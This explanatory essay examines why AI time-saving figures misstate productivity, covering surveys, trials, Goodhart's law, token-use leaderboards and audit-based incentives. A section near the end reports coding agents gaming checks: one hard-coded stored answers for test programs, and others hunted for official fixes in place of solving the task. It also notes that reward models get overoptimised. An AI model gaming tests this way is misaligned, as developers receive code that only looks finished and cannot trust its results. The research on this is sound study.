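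The argument assumes that a third more of every kind of work is worth a third more. If the company has little use for extra work of any kind, value could rise by less than 33%. The argument also assumes that the engineer knows how much AI helps with each task and picks the most valuable mix of tasks. METR points out that people divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, and that their employers may not reward the most valuable work. People may also use AI on a task to learn the tool, even when it doesn't help yet.

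Mistakes like these can reverse the order. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI greatly speeds up work on documents, and switches to seven documents and two pull requests a day. This takes eight hours with AI and would take nine without, so uplift on new tasks is 12.5%, below the 33% on old tasks. By METR's formula, the value of the day's work has fallen by 6%. This kind of mistake is plausible because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

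### Work that nobody would do by hand

Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI lets them do it quickly. In this analogy, AI may be more like a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota than a discount on every car. Many people would then drive a Cadillac, but they would not each have saved its old price.

One of the two researchers started building apps for personal use once Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, could make a working app from a single request. Building them by hand would have taken months. Earlier AI tools had made it much quicker, but not quick enough to be worth the effort.

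That history limits how much the apps can be worth. Suppose an app takes 200 hours to build by hand, took 10 hours with an earlier tool and now takes one. Someone who wouldn't build it when it took 10 hours must value it at less than 10 hours of their time, so building it now gains them less than nine hours' worth of value. But the time saved compared with building it by hand is 199 hours.

A task that people take on only because AI makes it quicker may still be valuable. If they would have started doing it after a slight speedup, it was nearly worth doing before, and a large speedup is then worth a lot. The benefit depends on how much quicker the task had to become before people would do it.

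It is also hard to work backwards from how people use AI today. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculates how much total output rises when AI makes some tasks five times as fast. The answer depends on how easily people can replace one kind of work with another, and on whether those tasks take up 10% of their time before AI arrives or afterwards:

| Can more of one task make up for less of another? | Tasks took 10% of time before AI | Tasks take 10% of time with AI |
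|---|---|---|
| Not at all | +8.7% | +40% |
| Moderately, so shares of time stay the same | +17.5% | +17.5% |
| Easily | +40% | +8.7% |

The right-hand column shows what a company would usually see. Its staff now spend a tenth of their time on tasks that AI has made five times as fast. If one kind of work can't make up for another, those tasks must have taken about 36% of their time before, so the speedup freed many hours and the gain is 40%. If one kind of work can easily make up for another, the tasks took only about 2% before, people now do more of them mainly because they are quicker, and the gain is 9%. A company that knows only the present share can't tell which of these gains it has made.

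Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work people wouldn't otherwise spend time on. For example, Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. Measured by time saved, that doubles a working day, but few people would spend eight hours a day doing literature reviews by hand.

### Estimating productivity from chat transcripts

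The same difficulty affects one of the best-known estimates of what AI could do for the economy, from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory had Claude, the company's chatbot, read 100,000 of its conversations with users. For each one, Claude estimated how long the task would take a competent professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and AI reduced that by about 80%. In an extreme case, users finished curriculum work in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours.

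Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and weighted the tasks by their share of wages. METR summarises the result as follows. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks by this weighting, and an 80% time saving makes those tasks five times as fast. The implied gain in output is:

**0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.177**

METR puts this at roughly 17%. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.8% a year, the figure Anthropic published for US labour productivity growth if the whole economy adopted the AI models of late 2025.

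An 80% saving on 11% of people's work would free only 8.8% of their time. The formula gives about twice that figure because it assumes people keep spending 11% of their time on those tasks and produce five times as much. The middle row of Cunningham's table shows this case.

O*NET's lists describe jobs as they were before AI, so METR would normally expect an estimate based on them to be too low. But METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, because each O*NET task covers many different pieces of work. The fivefold speedup comes from the work people brought to Claude, but the calculation applies it to everything in the same category.

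For example, a translator might spend nine hours a week on contracts and one hour on routine emails. AI lets the translator do the emails five times as fast but doesn't help with the contracts. The transcripts contain only emails, so they show an 80% saving. Applying that figure to all ten hours gives an estimated saving of eight hours a week, but the translator saves only 48 minutes.

Suppose the translator uses those 48 minutes to translate more emails, ones nobody needed translated before. Translation still takes ten hours a week, as the formula assumes, and every email in the transcripts still shows a large saving, but the gain could be close to nothing. METR argues that if people switch to tasks that matter less often enough, even an enormous speedup on the tasks in the transcripts may add only a little value.

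Anthropic itself acknowledged several problems. Claude can't see the time people spend checking or improving its work after a conversation ends, and people are more likely to bring it tasks that it does well. Tamkin and McCrory also tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude's estimates tended to be too long, though their correlation with the real times was 0.44, not far below the 0.50 for developers' estimates. However, the calculation assumes that models won't improve for ten years, which makes it too pessimistic about future AI.

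Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate in January using a million conversations and data from businesses that build Claude into their own software. It reduced the gain on each task according to how often Claude seemed to succeed at it. That lowered the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for the chatbot and 1.0 for business use. Without this adjustment, the estimate was 0.7 to 0.9 points if slow tasks hold up the rest of a job, and 2.2 to 2.6 if people can easily shift towards the tasks AI does fastest.

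The estimate also depends heavily on how Anthropic treated rare tasks. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, and chose that cutoff because it reproduced the original 1.8. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year.

The revision addresses unreliable answers and bottlenecks, but not METR's main objection, because it still assumes the same speedup for everything within an O*NET task. It came out four months before METR's note, so it wasn't a reply. In Anthropic's next relevant report, published in June, 86% of users surveyed reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of what they could do and 69% in quality (Anthropic, 2026). These were frequent Claude users who chose to respond, so the percentages don't apply to workers in general. But they are a reminder that a time estimate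 leaves out a lot when people use AI for work they couldn't do at all before.

### Asking people about value instead of speed

METR's 2026 survey asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. One question was how much faster they did their tasks with AI. Three others were about value. For example, one was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and another was how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

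The median answer for speed was three times as fast, a time saving of 67%. The median answers to the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. METR had predicted a gap in this direction, because people would do more tasks that AI had made quicker but that weren't very important. The gap could also arise because people answer more cautiously when a question is hard to understand.

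The value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers but didn't. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

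METR's study of its staff's Claude Code transcripts doesn't rely on people's memories, but it measures only the new tasks. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful work in each transcript without AI. METR divided this by the time the staff had spent, which it estimated from when they typed messages. For the seven people in the study, the estimated time without AI was between 1.5 and 13 times the time spent with it. The person with the highest ratio usually had more than two agents running at once.

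METR thinks the staff's real productivity gains were well below these figures. In a check of eight pull requests by one staff member, about half were things that person wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up 47% of the estimated hours. The model also tended to estimate longer times than people did, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of two or three. Staff also spend only part of the day coding. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, or 2.5 times as much.

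The gains may still be large. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, and METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate what that was worth. If coding was half of a researcher's job, and value follows the same square-root formula as for METR's engineer, the researcher's output is now worth √8, or about 2.8, times as much.

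Kwa's result depends little on how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other, staying between 2.75 and 2.9 across the range Kwa considers plausible. If other work limits how useful more code is, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them much more time for everything else. If code can replace other work, a smaller speedup is enough to produce the same increase, because researchers spend more of the day coding.

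The estimated benefit from AI falls to a multiple of between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps mostly with unimportant code, and to around 2 if AI also writes almost twice as many lines to do the same thing. Kwa's best guess is 2.5. Kwa gives examples of barely useful code from METR, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. Others at METR disagree with the analysis, and it assumes that researchers write code because it's useful and not because writing it with AI is fun. But a multiple of 2.5 would be a very large benefit, even though it's less than a third of what you'd estimate from the amount of code.

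### What people do with the time they save

When AI saves time on a useful task, the benefit still depends on what the worker does with that time. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave Fortune (2025) the example of drafting an email faster with AI, then asked, "Is the marginal task I'm shifting my work toward a productive task?"

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Among chatbot users, 85% said they put saved time into other work tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Fortune reported that more than 80% of the saved time went to other tasks, but the 85% is a share of users, who could give more than one answer, and doesn't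 measure how much time went to each activity.

Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. About 8% of users whose employers did nothing to support chatbots had taken on new tasks, and about twice that share had where employers did support them. Of the new tasks related to AI, 35% involved checking its output or making sure people used it properly. Many teachers, for instance, now had to detect homework written by AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work because of chatbots, which a measure of users' time savings would miss.

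Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, users' earnings and hours had changed about as much as those of similar people who didn't use chatbots. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction.

This doesn't show that people wasted the time they saved. The savings were small, averaging 3% in the paper's 2025 version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. If workers received half of a 3% gain as higher pay, their earnings would rise by 1.5%, which the study can't rule out. Employers could also have kept the whole benefit. The researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't check whether firms that adopted chatbots sold more.

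Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in Korea in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the past week said it reduced their working time by 3.8% on average. They also estimated how their output compared with before AI. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so workers who saved more time did not tend to report larger increases in output.

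Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gains as leisure during working hours. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because people can use the same speedup either to save time or to produce more. If AI lets two people write ten hours' worth of reports in nine, one might stop after nine hours while the other works the full ten and writes 11% more reports. AI has helped both equally, but in a survey of workers like these, those who saved the most time would have increased their output the least. Errors in people's estimates would also push the correlation towards zero.

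The survey gives a good reason not to convert reported time savings directly into output, but it doesn't show that AI left output unchanged. The evidence on leisure is more direct, though extra leisure accounts for only part of the saving. Among users, the share of work time spent on breaks and idling rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. A 3.8% saving on 35 hours of active work would be an hour and 20 minutes.

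The Danish and Korean results may differ because one survey asked people what they did with saved time while the other asked about hours of active work. Someone who moves straight on to another task but also takes slightly longer breaks might mention only the task.

A randomized trial gives better evidence that the time savings are real, but less evidence about what workers did instead. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 companies for six months. They randomly chose some to receive Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into their existing email, document and meeting programs. Workers who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours.

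In an earlier version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues also reported somewhat faster work on documents but no significant change in time spent in meetings. They suggest that Copilot mainly changed the parts of work that people could alter on their own. People can answer email faster without asking anyone, but shortening a meeting requires the others to agree. Companies may therefore have to reorganise work before they see the full benefit, and a trial that gives the tool to scattered individuals won't show what happens when they do. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft.

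Having fewer emails to answer in the evening would barely change a company's output, but most employees would be glad of it. In the Korean survey, job satisfaction rose more among people who saved more time, even after Suh and Oh accounted for changes in output. On a scale from −5 to 5, saving 10% of working time was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points, compared with 0.07 for producing 10% more. The survey can't show that the saved time caused the rise in satisfaction, since people who like AI might give more positive answers to both questions.

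Leisure also fits into Cunningham and Whitfill's framework, where value can mean whatever the person deciding cares about. METR's engineer could use AI to finish the usual four documents and four pull requests in six hours, then go home. The company would get the same output and the engineer would gain two hours a day, though the company might reasonably object that it pays for eight hours. An economist who counted only documents and pull requests would miss the benefit to the engineer, who would consider it large.

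People also care which tasks they spend their time on. Suh and Oh asked workers which tasks gave them a sense of achievement, and found that AI had increased the share of time spent on those tasks in some occupations and reduced it in others. A designer who no longer has to fill in expense forms has a better job, even if the extra hour of design produces nothing the company can sell. But if AI does the designs and the designer spends the hour on more expense forms, the job is worse, even though AI saved just as much time.

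## What happens when time saved becomes the target

A time-saved figure can leave out errors, repairs and changes in what people work on, even when nobody is trying to improve the figure. In METR's first trial, developers earned the same hourly rate however long an issue took, so the timing gave them no reason to work differently. If METR had paid them for time saved, they would have had a reason to neglect what the figure leaves out. They could have earned more by writing fewer tests, leaving awkward bugs for colleagues or logging fewer minutes.

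The results of a trial may stop applying once a firm turns them into a target. Suppose a trial finds that AI saves 30% of working time with no increase in errors, and the firm then gives a bonus to everyone who saves at least 30%. Nobody's pay depended on the saving during the trial, so people may check their work less carefully once the bonus is introduced, and errors may rise.

### How a good measure becomes a bad target

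People usually state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, originally argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal.

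Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Suppose a call centre promotes the agents with the largest time savings. They are probably good at the job, but they probably also had some luck, such as easy customers that month. If chance accounts for half of the variance in agents' scores, someone who scores 20 points above average is likely to be only about 10 points better than average. This happens with every imperfect measure, but the centre still gets better agents than it would by picking at random.

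Extremal Goodhart happens when a target pushes people beyond the range in which the measure worked. Support agents might cut chats from ten minutes to eight by making less small talk, but to reach three minutes they might have to end chats before the customer has explained the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, points out that this is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change is sudden.

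In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure without changing whatever made it a reliable indicator. A firm's most productive programmers may use AI heavily because so much of their work suits it. If the firm orders everyone else to use AI as much, usage will rise, but output may not.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, an employee with a target for time saved could ask AI for reports that nobody needs, because each would count as hours saved over writing it by hand.

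Pushing too hard on a measure can be useless or harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that which one happens depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. Harm is more likely if the gap is usually small but occasionally enormous. Unchecked AI work may fit that description, because most errors take minutes to fix but a few lose a client. This is an inference from the mathematics, not something they measured.

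### Paying for speed but not for care

A speed target can do harm even if nobody cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure well. Paying for the measured parts makes people work harder at them but draws attention away from the rest. Critics of paying teachers by test scores argue, for example, that teachers might neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the tested skills.

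Suppose an analyst can draft a brief with AI in 30 minutes and check it in another 30, while writing it by hand would take 90. One draft in five contains an error, and a check always finds it. Each brief brings in $100, and each escaped error later costs the firm $600. The firm can count briefs but can't easily see errors, so it pays $30 per brief:

| In an eight-hour day | Checks every brief | Checks none |
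|---|---|---|
| Time per brief | 60 min | 30 min |
| Time saved | 33% | 67% |
| Briefs handed over | 8 | 16 |
| Average number of escaped errors | 0 | 3.2 |
| Analyst's pay | $240 | $480 |
| **Firm's result before pay** | **+$800** | **−$320** |

The analyst can double both their pay and the time saved by not checking the briefs, but the firm then goes from making $560 a day after pay to losing $800. The firm loses even more if the bonus makes the analyst work longer. In a ten-hour day, the analyst would hand over 20 unchecked briefs, and the firm would lose $400 before paying them.

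A fixed salary of $240 a day would solve the problem in this example. The analyst would earn the same either way and would have no reason to refuse if the firm asked for checks on every brief. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the case for bonuses on other parts that compete for the same attention.

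A salary without a bonus only works if people will still do a fair day's work and don't dislike checking more than drafting. An analyst who finds checking tedious may skip it even on a salary. Paying by the piece makes more sense if the firm can guarantee quality in some other way, but Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that even then workers may neglect the machines they share. A large program is a bit like a shared machine, since code that works today can still make next month's changes harder.

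### Firms that rewarded people for using AI

The best-documented cases concern firms that rewarded people for using AI, not for saving time with it. These firms counted tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, which usually determine how much it costs to use. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use.

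A measure can become a target even if the company never attaches a bonus to it. Amazon had told employees that token use wouldn't count in their performance reviews, but several still worried that managers were watching it. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about inflating their token use to avoid being seen as using too little AI, rather than to top the leaderboard.

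Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that in October Amazon vice president Terk Terkowitz called counts of tokens and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. Terkowitz warned that using them as targets could raise costs and make the company's software needlessly complicated, and told engineers to report when AI didn't help with their work.

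Terkowitz also wrote that the same metrics correlate well with the results Amazon wants. Both claims can be true, because token use may be a good sign of who has found AI useful as long as nobody is trying to increase it. But Terkowitz thought it was appropriate for people to use the metrics, with care, when thinking about their careers, which could give engineers a reason to inflate the numbers again.

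An employee at Meta built a ranking of about 85,000 workers by token use, which came down after the press reported on it. Roytburg quotes Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, as saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Even if that is right, an average engineer who spent as much might not gain as much, because the best engineer may have had better uses for the tokens.

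The rewards seem to have been expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, and SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, describes AI costs rising without a matching increase in business value. High spending can be justified, but money spent running a model on useless tasks is wasted.

Firms did have a reason to encourage AI use. Conaway (2026) explains in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* that many developers distrust AI's output and resist using it regularly, and that supporters of the leaderboards wanted to change this. If people won't try a new tool without encouragement, rewarding them for trying it could be worthwhile even though some of the use is pointless. The reward is harder to justify once most people have tried the tool, because it then mainly encourages them to use it more than they need to.

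The closest case to a target for speed itself also comes from Amazon. In 2025, engineers there said managers had raised expectations and shortened deadlines as AI tools spread, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. Some teams had to deliver the same amount of code with half as many developers. One engineer said a website feature that used to take a few weeks often had to be ready within a few days.

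Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that these engineers would check AI's code less carefully. This is an inference, because complaints about deadlines don't show how many errors got through. But it fits the workslop survey, in which people who had sent colleagues poor AI work mostly blamed having too much to do.

### Models that pass the check without doing the task

AI developers have a similar problem when they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score called a reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Developers want working programs and helpful answers, but they can't judge every attempt by hand, so they use a proxy reward, such as whether code passes tests or whether another model predicts that a person would approve of the answer. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without doing what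 the developers wanted.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used models from the GPT-3 family to measure how a proxy fails when it is optimised. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in large numbers, so the researchers treated one large reward model's scores as the truth instead. They trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models to imitate it, and then optimised answers to score highly on the imitations. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores for those answers first rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

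In one method, they generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The true score then followed this curve:

**true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)**

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers are from what the original model would typically write, and the true score starts at zero. The constant *α* is how fast the score rises at first, and *β* is how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. The score peaks when *d* is *α*/(2*β*) and is back at zero at twice that distance. Beyond that, the answers are worse than if nobody had optimised them.

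The researchers chose this formula after picking the best of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they picked from up to 60,000. Larger imitations trained on more ratings led to better true scores. A penalty for moving too far from the original model didn't raise the peak and had much the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues point out that regressional Goodhart can't easily explain the fall, because ordinary noise would only make the true score rise more slowly.

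Models have changed a lot since the 2022 experiment, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found a similar rise and fall when models were trained without a separate reward model.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 programming tasks to look for reward hacking in coding agents. The tasks ranged from a small program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined those features in the ways the written instructions called for. For a database, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a hidden test would require all three in one request.

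Agents from every developer passed nearly all of the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a small part of the differences between runs. One agent had to build a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run. It wrote 2,900 lines of code that recognised the test programs and looked up stored answers.

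Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some. More rounds of revision didn't reliably help, since they gave agents more chances both to improve the program and to find shortcuts.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which may be too harsh. Storing the answers is clearly cheating, but an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would also do worse on the hidden tests. The difference hardly matters to a developer who looks only at the visible tests, because the program seems finished in both cases.

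Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models look for an existing answer instead of solving the problem themselves. Nearly every model did this on some problems, mostly the hardest ones. They searched places such as the project's history for the official fix, even though Gui had made sure it wasn't available. Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answer could be found.

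### How hard and how fast each target is pushed

An employee with a speed target and a model with tests to pass can both score well by neglecting whatever nobody measures. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the damage depends on how much power goes into optimising the measure, which differs enormously between the two. An employee may come across only a few shortcuts in a year and may decline them out of professional pride, concern for colleagues or fear of getting caught. Managers can also notice the problem and drop the target, as Amazon did with its leaderboard.

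Over a vast number of attempts, training can reinforce any shortcut that scores well, including ones the developers never thought of. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Developers can stop the training or change the reward, but first they have to notice that the true result has stopped improving, even though the proxy reward may still be rising.

A vendor's product metric probably falls between the two. Suppose a company that sells a coding assistant wants users to accept more of its suggestions. It could try several versions on thousands of customers and keep the one whose suggestions are accepted most often. This is faster than changing how a workforce behaves but involves far fewer attempts than training a model. If users accept suggestions more often when they sound confident, the company might end up with an assistant that sounds more confident but isn't more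 accurate.

The comparison is also imperfect because these experiments rewarded models for passing tests or satisfying raters, not for saving time. They are good evidence that proxies can fail when they become targets, but they don't show how often a time target fails in an office. The two problems could make each other worse. A model that has learned to pass visible tests will sometimes produce code that only looks finished, and a developer with a bonus for speed has less reason to check whether it works.

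### Rewards that take quality into account

One remedy is to pay for quality as well as speed. Suppose the firm audits one in ten of the analyst's briefs at random and deducts money for each error it finds. By not checking, the analyst earns an extra $30 and lets through 0.4 errors each hour. Checking pays only if each error costs the analyst more than $75 on average. Because the audit finds only one error in ten, the deduction has to be more than $750, or over three days' pay.

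Such a large deduction would be unfair in a real job, where even careful people miss some errors. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, stronger incentives create this problem by exposing workers to more bad luck. A bonus for quality, like the one Alibaba paid on most chats, is gentler.

A firm can also pay a salary and use audits to find out whether people are checking. If the analyst stops checking, an audit of one brief in ten has an 89% chance of finding at least one error in the first 100 briefs, which the analyst produces in just over six working days. The manager could then talk to the analyst instead of docking their pay.

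As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating tasks that are easy to measure from those that aren't. One analyst could draft briefs and earn a bonus for output, while a salaried colleague checks them. The colleague would have no reason to rush, but the analyst might care less about errors that someone else is there to catch, and could produce more briefs than the colleague has time to check.

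Hidden tests check AI models much as random audits check office work. Their value depends on staying hidden, because training a model to pass them would turn them into another proxy reward. Office audits have the same weakness if people know exactly which briefs or figures the auditor will look at.

### Lijo's checklist for time-saved claims

Auditing only work done with AI can't show whether AI increased the number of errors. Lijo therefore recommends blind audits of finished work from people with and without AI, as part of a ten-point checklist for anyone who reports that AI saves time:

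1. State which average the headline uses, and which workers and tasks it covers.
2. Time people both with and without AI instead of asking them how much time they saved.
3. Audit finished work from both groups blind, and report the difference in errors with a confidence interval.
4. If AI saves time but adds errors, or the reverse, report the break-even error cost.
5. Where the data exist, report how long people spent checking and what they repaired.
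6. Report the cost of running the model separately, in money.
7. Allow for the fact that tasks done by the same person are related, and use a suitable statistical method if there are few workers.
8. Choose subgroups before seeing the data, or choose them with one half of the data and measure them with the other. Give a range for any claim about the share of tasks that AI helps with.
9. Support any claim that work needs no review with enough error-free audits of that kind of work.
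10. Publish the plan for the analysis in advance, and state how likely the study is to detect an effect.

In a simulation with 16 workers, Lijo found that treating every task as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true effect only 88% of the time. A report that relied on this method would present its results as more certain than they are.

Choosing subgroups after seeing the results can be even more misleading. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of doing any task correctly. A firm tests it ten times on each of 200 tasks and labels a task reliable if at least nine attempts succeed. By chance, about 38% of tasks will pass, with an average success rate of 93% in the test. The firm might then stop reviewing those tasks, even though about one in five attempts will still fail. Testing the chosen tasks again with new attempts would give a success rate of about 80%.

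Audits can also mislead by missing errors. Suppose 20% of briefs written with AI contain errors, compared with 10% of those written by hand, and the auditors find half of the errors in each group. They will report 10% and 5%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to five. The break-even error cost then looks twice as high as it is, which makes the tool seem safer. Missing the same share of errors in both groups can't create a false gap, but Lijo acknowledges that an audit can create one if it catches one kind of error better than another.

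The checklist works better for trials than for ordinary workplaces. A firm could follow all ten points, find that AI saves time without adding errors, and then make the result unreliable by rewarding speed. An eleventh point could cover what participants stood to gain by finishing sooner. The checklist also doesn't cover whether people moved to less valuable tasks, so a study could satisfy every point and still overstate how much the saved time was worth.

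### Quality measures are proxies too

One reasonable objection is that quality scores are also proxies and take much longer to collect than times. Manheim (2020) accepts in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable with any metric. In the BCG trial, graders gave high marks to well-written notes that recommended the wrong brand, so a firm that rewarded both speed and persuasive writing would have encouraged work that reached the wrong answer.

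A second measure helps most if the easiest way to improve the first makes the second worse. If people skip checks to finish more briefs, for example, an audit will find more errors. Persuasiveness is a poor second measure for speed because AI can improve both while the recommendation gets worse.

The rarer errors are, the more audits it takes to find them. Auditing one brief in ten, at 30 minutes each, adds an average of three minutes per brief, which is small compared with the 30 minutes the careful analyst saves. But if only 1% of briefs contain an error, the firm would need about 300 audits, or 150 hours, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That may be worthwhile for medical advice but not for routine internal summaries.

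A firm that can't afford audits can still collect time figures without rewarding people for them. Its employees would have to believe that the figures won't be used this way, and Amazon's employees doubted the company's assurance that token use wouldn't count. The firm could make its promise more believable by giving managers only the totals for large groups, so that they couldn't use the figures to judge individuals.
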